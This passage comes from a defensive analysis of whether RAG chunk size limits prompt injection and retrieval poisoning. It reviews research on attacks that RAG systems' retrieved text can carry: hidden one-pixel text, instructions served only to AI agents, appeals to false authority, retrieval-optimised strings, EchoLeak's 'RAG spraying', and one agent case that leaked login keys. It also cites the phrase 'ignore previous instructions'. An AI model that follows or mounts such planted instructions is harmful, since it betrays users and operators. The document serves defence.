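However, changes of around ten files had a lower rate of later bugs than even the smallest changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. This is a correlation, and small changes may differ from large ones in other ways, but it is some evidence that shorter is not always easier to review.

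Many people barely read legal text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, had 39 people complete tasks on websites where a privacy policy containing malicious commands popped up. All but one accepted the policy, although the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations. In an earlier study, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch put outlandish clauses in the terms of service of an invented social network, and most participants agreed without objecting.

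People may therefore skip a long document when they would have read a short passage, which favours premise 2. But these participants were trying to get past the legal text to something else. An approver with the same attitude can approve 48 chunks without reading them as easily as one manual. To test the effect of length directly, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a short policy.

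### Text that no reader can see

Some attackers hide their instructions completely. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes web pages with text shrunk to a single pixel, made almost transparent, or placed in code comments and page metadata. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), an 11-day field test in April, used white text one pixel high to give instructions to visiting AI agents.

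Chunk length does not affect this kind of concealment, because white text on a white page is invisible in a passage of any length. Showing reviewers the extracted text solves this, since a hidden instruction appears there as readable words. Anything the extractor drops, such as a code comment, never reaches the model. Some Unicode characters are invisible even in plain text, so the extractor has to remove them or the review screen has to mark them.

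Reading the stored text also helps against websites that show different content to different visitors. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) warns that a malicious site could serve instructions only to particular AI agents and harmless content to everyone else. A reviewer who opens the page in a browser might then see the harmless version, while the stored text shows what the system fetched.

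The original page is still useful for comparison, since words that appear in the extracted text but not on the visible page are suspicious in themselves. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, Chen and colleagues found that models caught some attacks in one version of a page and missed them in another. If the same is true of human reviewers, they will catch more attacks with the extracted text and the original page side by side.

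### The reading load for one manual

A reviewer who reads 300 tokens (roughly 225 words) a minute needs 40 minutes to read the 12,000-token supplier manual, whether it is split into 3 chunks or 48. If opening each chunk and recording a verdict takes another ten seconds, 48 chunks add eight minutes and 3 chunks add half a minute. Short chunks can therefore save time only if reviewers read just the ones that a screener has flagged.

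The time they save depends on what causes the screener's false alarms. The table shows how much reading time false alarms would add in the earlier example of 1,000 clean manuals, where the screener wrongly flags 0.5% of 250-token chunks.

| Chunk length | Time to read one flagged chunk | False alarms, if the rate per chunk is the same at every length | False alarms, if particular sentences cause them |
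|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 50 seconds | 240 alarms, 3.3 hours | 240 alarms, 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 tokens | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 60 alarms, 3.3 hours | 238 alarms, 13 hours |
| 4,000 tokens | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 15 alarms, 3.3 hours | 231 alarms, 51 hours |

Short chunks cut reading time from 51 hours to 3.3 if particular harmless sentences cause the false alarms, but they save no time if the false alarm rate per chunk is the same at every length.

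An operator can reduce how much reviewers read without storing short chunks. The review screen can show only the 250 tokens around the suspicious words in a 4,000-token chunk, with a button to reveal the rest if the reviewer needs context. The screener must then report where it found the problem, which it can do if it scans the chunk in short windows.

Software that highlights suspicious phrases can save more time. Reviewers working for Nguyen and colleagues used such software to check 50 memory entries in about 7 minutes, compared with an hour by hand. But a reviewer who relies on highlights may skip whatever the software failed to mark. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a single busy agent could produce thousands of entries a day, which would soon overwhelm its reviewers.

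A long run of false alarms may also make reviewers less likely to recognise a real attack. In laboratory studies of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a target more often when targets are rare. Suppose the screener catches one real attack along with the false alarms from the 1,000 clean manuals. If the false-alarm rate per chunk is the same at both sizes, the attack is one of 241 alarms with 250-token chunks and one of 16 with 4,000-token chunks.

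Judging a sentence is a different task from finding an object in a picture, so the effect on people who review chunks could be larger or smaller. An operator can measure it by adding harmless test instructions to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at each chunk length.

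## What chunk size does to the attack itself

Premise 3 is that an instruction buried in other text still works on the model, because the added text weakens the attack less than it weakens detection by the screener or reviewer.

Chunk size also affects the attack before the model reads anything. The splitter can cut the planted instruction in two, and the search may not return the chunk that contains it. Shorter chunks make a cut more likely, but in some cases they also make the planted text easier to retrieve.

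### Position in the prompt

Early evidence suggested that an attack hidden in the middle of a long text would be less effective. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared. The models answered best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points, and at worst was lower than with no documents at all.

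Those models had been asked to find a fact, whereas a planted instruction has to work on a model that isn't looking for it. BIPIA, an indirect prompt injection benchmark from the same year, tested planted instructions at the start, middle and end of the content. Those at the end generally worked best. The models in both papers are now several generations old.

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, which used tasks built for AI agents in coding, office work and the use of software tools. The researchers placed identical instructions at the start, middle or end of the files, messages and web pages the agents used. The table gives the attack success rate among runs in which the agent had read the instruction.

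| Tasks and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

In these tests, an instruction in the middle worked about as well for the attacker as one at the start. An instruction at the end worked better, although the clearest gain was with GPT-4o, the older model. Guo and colleagues suggest that an instruction at the end has more influence because the agent reads it shortly before acting.

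Putting the instruction at the end of the supplier manual may also hide it from checkers without making it any weaker. A screener that truncates long text never reaches the end, and the code reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues found one of the two defects less often when it was in the last file.

Chunking takes some of this choice away from the attacker, because the order of the chunks in the prompt usually depends on the search ranking. The last 250 tokens of the manual may end up at the start, middle or end of the retrieved text. With a single 4,000-token chunk, the instruction stays wherever the attacker put it. A lower limit makes it harder for the attacker to choose the position, but the results above suggest that this would weaken the attack only slightly.

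The type of text mattered more than the position. GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction in a code or data file. A supplier manual is more like a README than a data file, so a model may follow instructions in it about as often as those in a README. However, a RAG system may show the model only a chunk's text, without the file name that helps identify it as documentation.

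### Whether long text protects the model

Position tests do not measure the effect of text length. In the coding tasks, Guo and colleagues found slightly lower attack success in longer files, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reviewing research papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising emails, with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In the most effective handwritten attack, the planted text claimed to come from an authority, such as the organisers of the conference that would publish the paper. Averaged over the four tasks, this attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Without an attack, GPT-5.6 produced the outcome the attacker wanted 8% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B did so 10% of the time.

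Long text did not make these models safe. Injected instructions succeeded more often in the middle or at the end of the text than at the front, but in the agent tests the middle had no clear advantage over the start. Wording could make an even larger difference. When GPT-4.1 summarised emails, older attacks such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded at most 2% of the time, while the appeal to authority succeeded 68% of the time.

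The benchmark also compares the model with a screener on the same documents, which bears on premise 3. PIShield, a detector that raised no false alarms in these tests, missed 85% of the attacks in email threads. Llama-3.1-8B, without any defence, followed the same kind of attack in 70% or 97% of cases, depending on which of two conflicting tables in the paper is right. On either figure, the email threads hid the instruction from the detector much more often than they kept the model from following it. PIShield missed only 13% of the attacks in code review, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the material.

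Added text might make an attack stronger if the model has learned to resist instructions only in short passages. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore planted instructions. Attacks on it succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short texts, but 78% of the time on LongPIBench. Liu and colleagues say the attack was the same in both cases, but the 78% exactly matches the average of their results for the appeal to authority, which is stronger than the attack they name. The tasks also differed, so length may account for only part of the increase.

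A cleaner test needs short and long versions of the same text. *MINE* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, introduces a dataset of 694 short passages, each paired with an expanded version. The expanded versions average about 4,000 words and keep the sentence containing the answer to the user's question. Testing premise 3 requires comparing the attack success rate against an undefended model on both versions with a screener's detection rate on the same pairs.

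Current evidence supports a weak form of the premise. Models follow instructions buried in long text, and some screeners miss many of those instructions. The rate at which each effect changes with text length is much less certain.

Even a precise answer would be of little use in judging the chunk limit if the operator retrieves more chunks to make up for their shorter length. When sixteen 250-token chunks from different documents replace one 4,000-token chunk, the planted instruction still makes up 1% of the text, though the mixture may distract the model more or less than one continuous passage would.

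### When a boundary cuts the instruction

A chunk boundary that falls inside the instruction can weaken it by splitting it across two chunks. The chance of a split is easy to calculate if the splitter cuts at fixed intervals and the instruction is equally likely to start at any token.

With chunks of *S* tokens and an overlap of *o* tokens, a new chunk starts every *S* − *o* tokens. An instruction of *L* tokens fits whole into a chunk if it starts at one of that chunk's first *S* − *L* + 1 tokens. When the overlap is smaller than *L* − 1, each run of *S* − *o* possible starting points therefore contains *S* − *L* + 1 that keep the instruction whole. The other *L* − 1 − *o* starting points leave no chunk with a complete copy. The chance of a cut is

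(*L* − 1 − *o*) / (*S* − *o*).

If the shortest chunks, which are 250 tokens long, don't overlap, the 40-token instruction in the supplier manual is split at 39 of 250 possible starting points, or 15.6%. The table also shows results for overlaps of 25 tokens, a tenth of the shortest chunk, and of 39 tokens or more.

| Chunk length | No overlap | Overlap of 25 tokens | Overlap of 39 tokens or more |
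|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 15.6% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 4,000 tokens | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0% |

When chunks overlap, any passage up to one token longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one chunk. This preserves planted sentences as well as useful ones. With 1,000-token chunks, an overlap of a tenth repeats 100 tokens, so any planted passage of up to 101 tokens stays whole in at least one chunk.

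Even without overlap between chunks, an attacker can make a split less likely by shortening the instruction. A 15-token instruction has only a 5.6% chance of being split across 250-token chunks. If the document repeats the instruction in several places, at least one copy will usually stay whole.

The formula probably overstates the protection against an instruction written as one sentence. The recursive splitter that Chroma recommends cuts between words only as a last resort, so a 40-token sentence would normally stay whole. An instruction that runs over several paragraphs is more likely to be split, because this kind of splitter cuts at paragraph breaks first.

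Splitting the instruction between chunks may also fail to stop the attack. If the instruction opens with a false claim of authority and then asks the model to recommend the supplier, the second half could still work alone. The search might also return both halves for the same question. If the system gives the model the larger parent passages, the halves appear together again unless a parent boundary falls in the same place.

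### Survival in a simulated pipeline

In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) measured how often planted text stays intact after documents are split and is then retrieved by the search. They used an automated method to generate strings that lead a model to treat the text beside them as an instruction. In a simulated RAG system, they counted an attempt as a success only if the search returned the complete string and instruction together.

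With chunks of 500 characters, which Pasquini and colleagues call the usual default, the planted text survived about 80% of the time on average. Smaller chunks lowered this figure because they were more likely to split the planted text and left less room for the harmless text on a popular subject that helped the chunk match users' questions. Handwritten attacks survived less often, mainly because they contained line breaks where the splitter could cut.

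Five hundred characters is about 125 tokens, half the length of the shortest chunk in the supplier example. Some attacks therefore failed at a short but realistic chunk length. This is better evidence for a limit than the boundary formula alone. At 250 tokens, the same planted text would have more room and be less likely to be split, so more of it would probably survive.

An attack that survives chunking reaches the model but may still fail. In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues placed the attacks directly into prompts for four open models from 2023 and 2024, and an average of 91% succeeded. If survival and success were independent, about 73% of attacks would both survive splitting at 500 characters and succeed. Newer models may resist these particular strings, but that would not change how splitting affects the strings.

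### An attack designed for short chunks

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, a 2026 preprint by Nie, Li and colleagues, has the most detailed measurements of how chunk size affects attacks. They studied knowledge poisoning, not planted instructions. They tested PoisonedRAG, the source of the 90% success rate that Schneider cites from the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They also tested two more recent attacks, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, and their own attack, CRCP.

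Nie and colleagues ran the attacks on a simple system with neither chunking nor a reranker, and then on one with both. The table shows attack success with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

| Attack | No chunking or reranker | Chunking and a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
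| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The three older attacks lost most of their effectiveness. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell similarly on two other question sets, from 88% to 17% on HotpotQA and from 85% to 15% on MS MARCO. Published success rates from simple test systems may therefore greatly exaggerate the risk to a system with chunking and a reranker, at least from an attacker who does not adapt.

CRCP did adapt to chunking. Its planted passages each make sense on their own, still match the target question if the chunk boundaries move, and score well with a reranker. The attacker did not need to know the exact chunk settings. The attack's success rate hardly changed, and the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 45% to 14%.

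Nie and colleagues also tested CRCP at three chunk lengths. They compared ordinary chunking, which embeds each chunk separately, with late chunking, which runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing it. With late chunking, each chunk's vector therefore also reflects some of the surrounding text. The ranges below are for GPT-4o on Natural Questions and cover three search models and two rerankers.

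| Chunk length | Approximate tokens | Ordinary chunking | Late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 characters | 32 | 80–85% | 70–74% |
| 256 characters | 64 | 85–88% | 80–84% |
| 512 characters | 128 | 89–94% | 89–90% |

With ordinary chunking, cutting chunks from 512 characters to 128 lowered the attack's success rate by only about ten percentage points. An operator who made that cut would have chunks of roughly 24 words, too short for many complete answers, and would still face an attack that succeeded at least 80% of the time. Late chunking helped more at 128 characters, but most of its advantage was gone by 512.

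All three lengths are well below 250 tokens, so the large drops for the older attacks may not carry over to chunks of a more usual size. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question its best chunk kept. For PoisonedRAG, a typical document kept about 32% at 128 characters and about 71% at 512. According to the paper, rerankers reliably keep a chunk once it retains 70%, so at 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, chunking alone might do little to weaken even PoisonedRAG.

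In that case, the reranker would account for most of the fall to 13.3%. Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. When they tested CRCP with individual components removed, its success fell to 61% without the one that handles shifting chunk boundaries and to 56% without the one that targets the reranker. Both defences seem to matter, but these figures need some caution. For a third component, which keeps each passage coherent, the paper's text reports a loss of 19 points while its table shows 49.

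The results may also apply less directly to planted instructions. Rerankers score passages higher when they appear to answer the question, which a false answer does almost by definition. An instruction to recommend one supplier may look irrelevant to a question about delivery times, and the reranker would then be more likely to discard it. An attacker could put a plausible answer next to the instruction, but both would have to fit into the same chunk.

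### Chunks that the attacker writes whole

Shorter chunks can help the attacker in the search step. When a chunk contains one planted sentence and a lot of unrelated text, the unrelated text mostly determines the chunk's vector. If the attacker writes the whole chunk, every sentence can help it match a chosen question.

As a crude model, suppose that text written to match a question scores 0.8 for similarity, unrelated text scores 0.2, and a chunk's score is the average over its tokens. Forty matching tokens in an otherwise unrelated chunk give a score of about 0.30 if the chunk is 250 tokens long, 0.22 at 1,000 tokens and 0.21 at 4,000. To raise the score to 0.7, the attacker would have to write 83% of the chunk, which is about 210 tokens in the shortest chunk and about 3,300 in the longest.

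A low limit helps an attacker who can add a paragraph to someone else's document, such as a wiki page, because the paragraph may become its own chunk. A higher limit would have mixed it with the legitimate text around it. The limit matters less to an attacker who can submit a separate document, because splitters normally process each document separately. A short email, for example, is a single chunk at any of the three settings.

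In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such short items compete. They took 100 questions from each of eleven public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For every question, they planted one item and checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. The average document length in these collections ranges from 46 to 232 words, so most documents are about as long as a small chunk.

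An item that contained only the malicious instruction never appeared in the top five results. When Chang and colleagues added a short string of words that their software chose to match the question, the item appeared almost every time in most collections. Five to ten tokens were enough in seven of the collections. Generating the string cost as little as $0.21 per question and required only ordinary paid access to the embedding model.

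The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack. The attack was hardest where many legitimate documents already matched the question closely, since the planted item had to outrank them. For the supplier's customer, this suggests that a question that a dozen manuals cover in detail is safer than one that a single document mentions.

The attack works best if the attacker knows which embedding model the system uses. A string made for one small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time against an OpenAI model, although strings made for the OpenAI model averaged 74% success across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or searches that combine vectors with keyword matching, either of which might reject an item whose opening words make little sense.

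Getting the planted text into the prompt was also not always enough for the attack to succeed. In an email test with one AI agent, GPT-4o almost never ran the attacker's code, even though the search returned the planted email every time. When several agents shared the work, one version of the attack made GPT-4o leak private login keys in 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never received the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent.

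Every planted item in the test stood alone, so the results do not show that a sentence buried in other text can't be retrieved. The instruction in the supplier manual can be retrieved even if none of its own words match a question, as long as the honest text in the same chunk does.

This kind of exposure depends on the total amount of text retrieved from the manual. Smaller chunks seem to reduce it because each question brings in less neighbouring text. Suppose every part of the manual is equally likely to match a question. Retrieving one 4,000-token chunk then includes the planted instruction one time in three, while retrieving one 250-token chunk includes it one time in 48. But if the operator retrieves sixteen of the shorter chunks to compensate, the chance is again one in three.

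### EchoLeak and caps on chunks per document

EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability that Wiz describes, shows how an attacker might use chunking to get their text retrieved for many different questions. Chang and colleagues note that the attack used an email to extract sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, published its account in June 2025, and Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

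The attacker could not know what the recipient would ask Copilot, so Aim Labs described a long email with sections on many subjects an employee might ask about, such as staff onboarding or leave. Once the system split the email into chunks, each section could match a different group of questions. Aim Labs called this technique "RAG spraying".

Splitting the email gave each topic its own vector, which made retrieval more precise. Operators use small chunks for legitimate documents for the same reason.

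One possible response is to cap the number of chunks each document can contribute to a prompt. If the system retrieves twenty chunks and accepts at most two from each document, a single document can supply no more than a tenth of them. This would make it harder to fill the prompt with repeated false statements. A cap of one would also prevent two individually harmless passages from the same document from combining into an instruction.

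A cap on the number of chunks retrieved from each document would not have stopped the spraying that Aim Labs described, because the attack needs each question to retrieve only one section of the email. Nor would it stop the attacks by Chang and colleagues, which used one short item per question. PoisonedRAG avoids the cap by spreading its false statements over several documents. To limit that attack, the system would have to count chunks by author or source.

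Capping also relies on honest documents to outweigh the planted one. Nie and colleagues tested CRCP against two defences, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, that they describe as checking whether different documents agree. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, AstuteRAG lowered the attack's success rate from 92% to 73%, and TrustRAG lowered it to 69%. The researchers say the remaining attacks succeeded because a single passage was enough if the reranker put it first. A cap on its own would probably do less, since it brings in more documents without comparing them.

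A cap on how many chunks a document can add to the database would address spraying more directly. If an email could add only five chunks of 250 tokens, the attacker could cover about five subjects with it. The attacker might send ten emails instead, so the cap would also need to limit each sender's total. It should also be set in tokens, because five chunks of 4,000 tokens would admit 20,000 tokens.

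This rule suits email, since few legitimate messages are very long, but it would exclude most of a 48-chunk supplier manual. Similarly, if a user asks for a maintenance schedule that spans four chunks of the manual, a cap of two retrieved chunks would omit half of it. An operator could allow more chunks from staff-approved documents and fewer from outside email, provided that every chunk has a reliable record of its source.

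## What smaller chunks cost in retrieval quality

Shortening chunks for security also changes the answers that honest users get. How much answer quality drops depends on how much meaning a chunk loses when the splitter separates it from the surrounding text, and on whether the operator retrieves more chunks to compensate.

### Blended subjects and missing context

A long chunk's vector blends several subjects, so a question about one of them matches it weakly. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) measures this in a synthetic test with a short fact hidden in texts of more than 4,000 tokens. The search ranked the right text first 23% of the time when one vector represented a whole text, and 75% of the time when every 256 tokens had a separate vector.

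Chunks can also be too short. In the same test, 128-token chunks reached only 56%, and across all the paper's tests, 1,024-token chunks did best on average. Short chunks lose the names, conditions and definitions that give a sentence its meaning. Chroma gives the example of a paragraph about a connection timeout, split into single sentences. One chunk reads only "The default value is 30 seconds." A search for the connection timeout may miss it, and if a model does receive it, the chunk doesn't identify which setting has that default.

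Losing a condition is riskier than losing a name, because the answer can look complete without it. Suppose the supplier manual gives pumps a two-year warranty and, 400 tokens later, restricts it to pumps serviced by the supplier's own engineers. A 1,000-token chunk will often contain both statements, but 250-token chunks always separate them. If the model receives only the first statement, the purchasing staff will get the answer that every pump has a two-year warranty.

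*Adaptive Chunking* (2026) keeps chunks between 100 and 1,100 tokens because longer chunks dilute the embedding and shorter ones waste places in the search results.

### Recall and precision in tokens

Chroma's *evaluating chunking*, a technical report from 2024, scores a search by the tokens it returns. Token-level recall is the share of the relevant tokens that the search returned. Token-level precision is the share of the returned tokens that are relevant. If a question needs *N* tokens of the document, and the search returns *T* tokens of which *R* are relevant, then

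recall = *R* / *N* and precision = *R* / *T*.

When chunks overlap, a relevant token that appears in two of them counts once in *R* but twice in *T*.

For the warranty question, suppose that 70 tokens state the two-year period and 30 tokens state the condition, so *N* is 100.

| Chunks retrieved | Relevant tokens returned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 tokens, with both statements | 100 | 100% | 10% |
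| One of 250 tokens, with the period only | 70 | 70% | 28% |
| Four of 250 tokens, with both statements | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Four of 250 tokens, without the condition | 70 | 70% | 7% |

The single short chunk is nearly three times as precise as the long one, but mostly because it contains a quarter as much text. When both systems return 1,000 tokens, precision is recall multiplied by 100/1,000, so it adds no information. The comparison then depends on whether the search finds the chunk with the condition. Four short chunks can also come from four different parts of the manual, an advantage the table doesn't show. If the condition were 5,000 tokens away from the text it applies to, no 1,000-token chunk could include both.

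Chroma's own results change in the same way when the amount of text is equal. The company tested 472 questions on five collections with an OpenAI embedding model. With five chunks retrieved per question, cutting chunk length from 400 tokens to 200 raised precision from 2.7% to 5.2% and lowered recall from 89% to 87%. But the shorter chunks supplied half as much text. Ten 200-token chunks, which contain the same 2,000 tokens as five 400-token chunks, returned 93% of the relevant text, compared with 90% for the longer chunks.

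### Comparisons with the same amount of text

Many studies compare chunk sizes by retrieving the same number of chunks rather than the same amount of text, which favours long chunks. For example, LongRAG, a 2024 paper by Ziyan Jiang and colleagues, divided Wikipedia into units of about 4,000 tokens. The top result then contained the answer to 71% of Natural Questions, up from 52%, but it was also thirty times the usual length.

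Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, also fixed the number of chunks, but they published enough detail for a fairer comparison between equal amounts of text. They tested five chunk lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens on six sets of questions with two embedding models, Stella and Snowflake. A search succeeded if one of the top chunks contained the answer. For each model, the table compares one 1,024-token chunk with four 256-token chunks.

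| Question set | Average answer, in tokens | Stella, one of 1,024 | Stella, four of 256 | Snowflake, one of 1,024 | Snowflake, four of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 12.6 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 15% |
| Natural Questions | 6.8 | 35% | 68% | 48% | 63% |
| NewsQA | 5.2 | 52% | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| COVID-QA | 11.1 | 31% | 71% | 54% | 77% |
| TechQA | 46.9 | 62% | 67% | 72% | 68% |
| SQuAD | 3.9 | 39% | 82% | 43% | 80% |

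The short chunks do better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception is TechQA with Snowflake, where the gap is under four points on fewer than 500 questions. The paper's main discussion instead compares the top chunk at each length, and on that measure 1,024-token chunks do better than 256-token ones in 9 of the 12 cases.

This measure somewhat favours short chunks. Bhat and colleagues looked for the answer's exact words, so the chunk that reads "The default value is 30 seconds" would count as a success even if the model couldn't interpret it. They also made the long documents in four of the six sets by joining short ones, which may make the right passage easier to pick out from its unrelated neighbours.

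Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested complete answers and kept the amount of text the same across chunk sizes. They added chunks of 50 to 500 tokens in rank order until the prompt reached a set budget of between 500 and 10,000 tokens. The model could reply "NONE" if the text was insufficient, and it did so more often with longer chunks. Bennani and Moslonka attribute this to fewer separate passages fitting into the budget, and they recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens.

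That recommendation comes from one question set, Natural Questions, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The same model's answers got worse once the prompt held more than about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text. Twenty 250-token chunks or five 1,000-token chunks would exceed that limit. Bennani and Moslonka expect the limit to differ between models, so an operator has to find it for each one.

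Two other papers on document search fix the token budget. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) allowed 512 tokens for questions about research papers (Qasper) and 1,024 for programming questions answered from software documentation (FreshStack). *HiChunk* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allowed 4,096. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) fixed the budget inside a language model, which selected 4,096 tokens from its own long input. Sixteen pieces of 256 tokens worked best for the shortest and longest inputs, and four pieces of 1,024 worked best for those in between. A single piece of 4,096 failed badly on inputs of 64,000 tokens or more.

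None of these papers compares exactly five chunks of 1,000 tokens with twenty of 250. Together, they suggest that the shorter chunks would usually contain a short answer at least as often. They offer less evidence about longer explanations.

### Single facts and long explanations

The best chunk length depends heavily on how much text an answer needs. Answers in SQuAD are short facts such as names and dates. Using the Stella embedding model, Bhat and colleagues found the SQuAD answer in the top chunk 64% of the time with 64-token chunks and 39% with 1,024-token chunks. On TechQA, where technical answers average 47 tokens, that rate rose from 5% to 62% as the chunks grew.

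Much of the TechQA result may be explained by answers being split across chunks. By the boundary formula used earlier for planted instructions, a 47-token answer has a 72% chance of being split when chunks are 64 tokens long, an 18% chance at 256 tokens and a 4% chance at 1,024. If a chunk had to contain the whole answer to count, better search could not have prevented most of the failures at 64 tokens, though a model that received both halves might still have answered correctly. Splitting can't explain all the failures, because the formula leaves 28% of answers whole at 64 tokens, and the top five chunks contained the answer only 15% of the time.

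Mangla's results also differ by material. On Qasper, 512-character windows (about 128 tokens) and 256-token windows retrieved the same share of the evidence, 35%. On FreshStack, the longer windows scored about 6 points higher. The relevant passages there are often whole sections of documentation, so a longer window in the right section covers more of it.

Questions that need two separate facts are harder still. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) hid facts in books and counted how many chunks the search had to return before every question had all its evidence. For two-fact questions in the longest texts, it had to return the top 890 chunks. This is a worst-case figure that a single difficult question can set, but it suggests that an operator can't rely on a slightly larger *k* to retrieve both facts when the splitter has separated them.

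Finding the right document is much easier than finding the right passage. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) reports that on three collections, the top ten results included the right document at least about 95% of the time, whatever the chunk size. An operator who only checks whether the right document was retrieved may see no drop in quality from a low chunk size limit, even when the retrieved chunk omits a condition that changes the answer.

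### The embedding model

The best chunk length depends on the embedding model. When Bhat and colleagues looked only at the top-ranked chunk, Snowflake did best with 1,024 tokens on five of the six datasets, but Stella did so on only two. The paper's text says that Stella gains more from long chunks, which contradicts its own results. A limit that suits one model may therefore be wrong after a change to a newer one.

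The choice of embedding model can matter more than the chunk length. In Chroma's tests, 200-token chunks had a recall of 87% with the OpenAI model and 77% with MiniLM, a much smaller one. Halving the chunk length had lowered recall by only two points. Mangla found a similar gap on Qasper, where a better embedding model raised recall by about 11 points over the default search with the same chunks. An operator who wants short chunks for security may be able to recover more quality by improving the search than by raising the chunk size limit.

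### Overlap

Repeating some text at each boundary keeps more sentences whole but doesn't consistently improve search. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable gain from an overlap of 10% to 20%. In Chroma's tests with MiniLM and a fixed-length splitter, overlapping 250-token chunks by half raised recall from 77% to 82%. The same overlap made almost no difference with a splitter that divided text at paragraph and sentence boundaries. NVIDIA compared overlaps of 10%, 15% and 20% on financial questions and found 15% best, but only at one chunk length.

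A splitter that avoids cutting sentences seems to provide most of the benefit of overlap without duplicating text. An overlap of 20% keeps some planted instructions whole and turns the manual's 48 chunks into 60, which gives the screener a quarter more text to check and more chances to raise false alarms. An operator who uses short chunks for security has little reason to add overlap if the splitter already keeps sentences whole.

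### Parent passages

Lu and colleagues tested a cautious form of parent passage. Their system searches 200-token chunks and replaces the matching chunks with the surrounding section only if there are at least two of them, they make up enough of the section's length, and the section fits into the remaining prompt budget. The required share of the section's length rises from a third towards two thirds as the prompt fills.

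With Qwen3-32B, one of the models they tested, this raised the share of evidence retrieved from 77.7% to 81.0% on questions whose evidence filled much of a section. The share of expected facts in the answers rose from 64% to 68%. On questions about a single fact in a long book, the share of evidence retrieved rose only from 65.2% to 65.5%.

Longer passages can also displace better matches when the token budget is small. When Mangla added neighbouring chunks but kept the total at 512 tokens, recall on Qasper fell by about 8 points. Parent passages are therefore most useful for long explanations and large token budgets.

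Requiring two matches reduces the security risk that parent passages introduce, but does not eliminate it. If a 1,000-token section contains four 250-token chunks, two that rank high bring in the other two, and one of those could contain the planted instruction. Screening every chunk during ingestion is still more reliable.

### Splitting at headings

Mangla's splitter also keeps related text together, by starting a new chunk at each heading. It packs paragraphs, tables and code into chunks of up to 1,500 characters, or about 375 tokens. On Qasper, it found 7.5 points more of the evidence than fixed windows of either 512 characters or 256 tokens. On FreshStack, it beat the 512-character windows by 3.1 points but lost to the 256-token windows by 2.9.

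More elaborate splitting seems to improve retrieval only slightly over fixed-size chunks. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared eight methods on eleven sets of questions. The best method, which splits text where the meaning shifts, placed a relevant chunk in the top five 89.4% of the time on average. The figure for fixed 512-token chunks was 87.7%, and they took under a second to prepare. The methods produced chunks of different lengths, so this small gap may not be due to where they split the text.

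A related technique copies the document's title or the section's headings to the start of each chunk, which could supply the missing name in the timeout example. In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) searched collections of up to six million documents and found that including the title added little overhead and performed competitively in most settings. On a Wikipedia collection of a million documents, it improved recall by about 0.3 points with each of three embedding models. Mangla found no detectable benefit from heading paths, but his Qasper searches covered one paper at a time, so a title couldn't help identify the right document.

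Headings give an attacker who can edit the supplier manual some control over the chunks. The attacker can place a heading just before the planted instruction, so that the instruction starts a new chunk and is less likely to be cut. If the system copies headings into every chunk, a heading that is itself an instruction could appear in all 48. The operator can cap the length of copied headings, and should screen each chunk with its heading attached.

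Mangla's splitter also never divides a table or a block of code, so a very long one would exceed the 1,500-character limit. An attacker could hide an instruction in such a block to get a long chunk despite the limit. Enforcing the limit strictly would mean cutting oversized blocks, which would bring back some of the damage that splitting at headings avoids.

### Generated summaries

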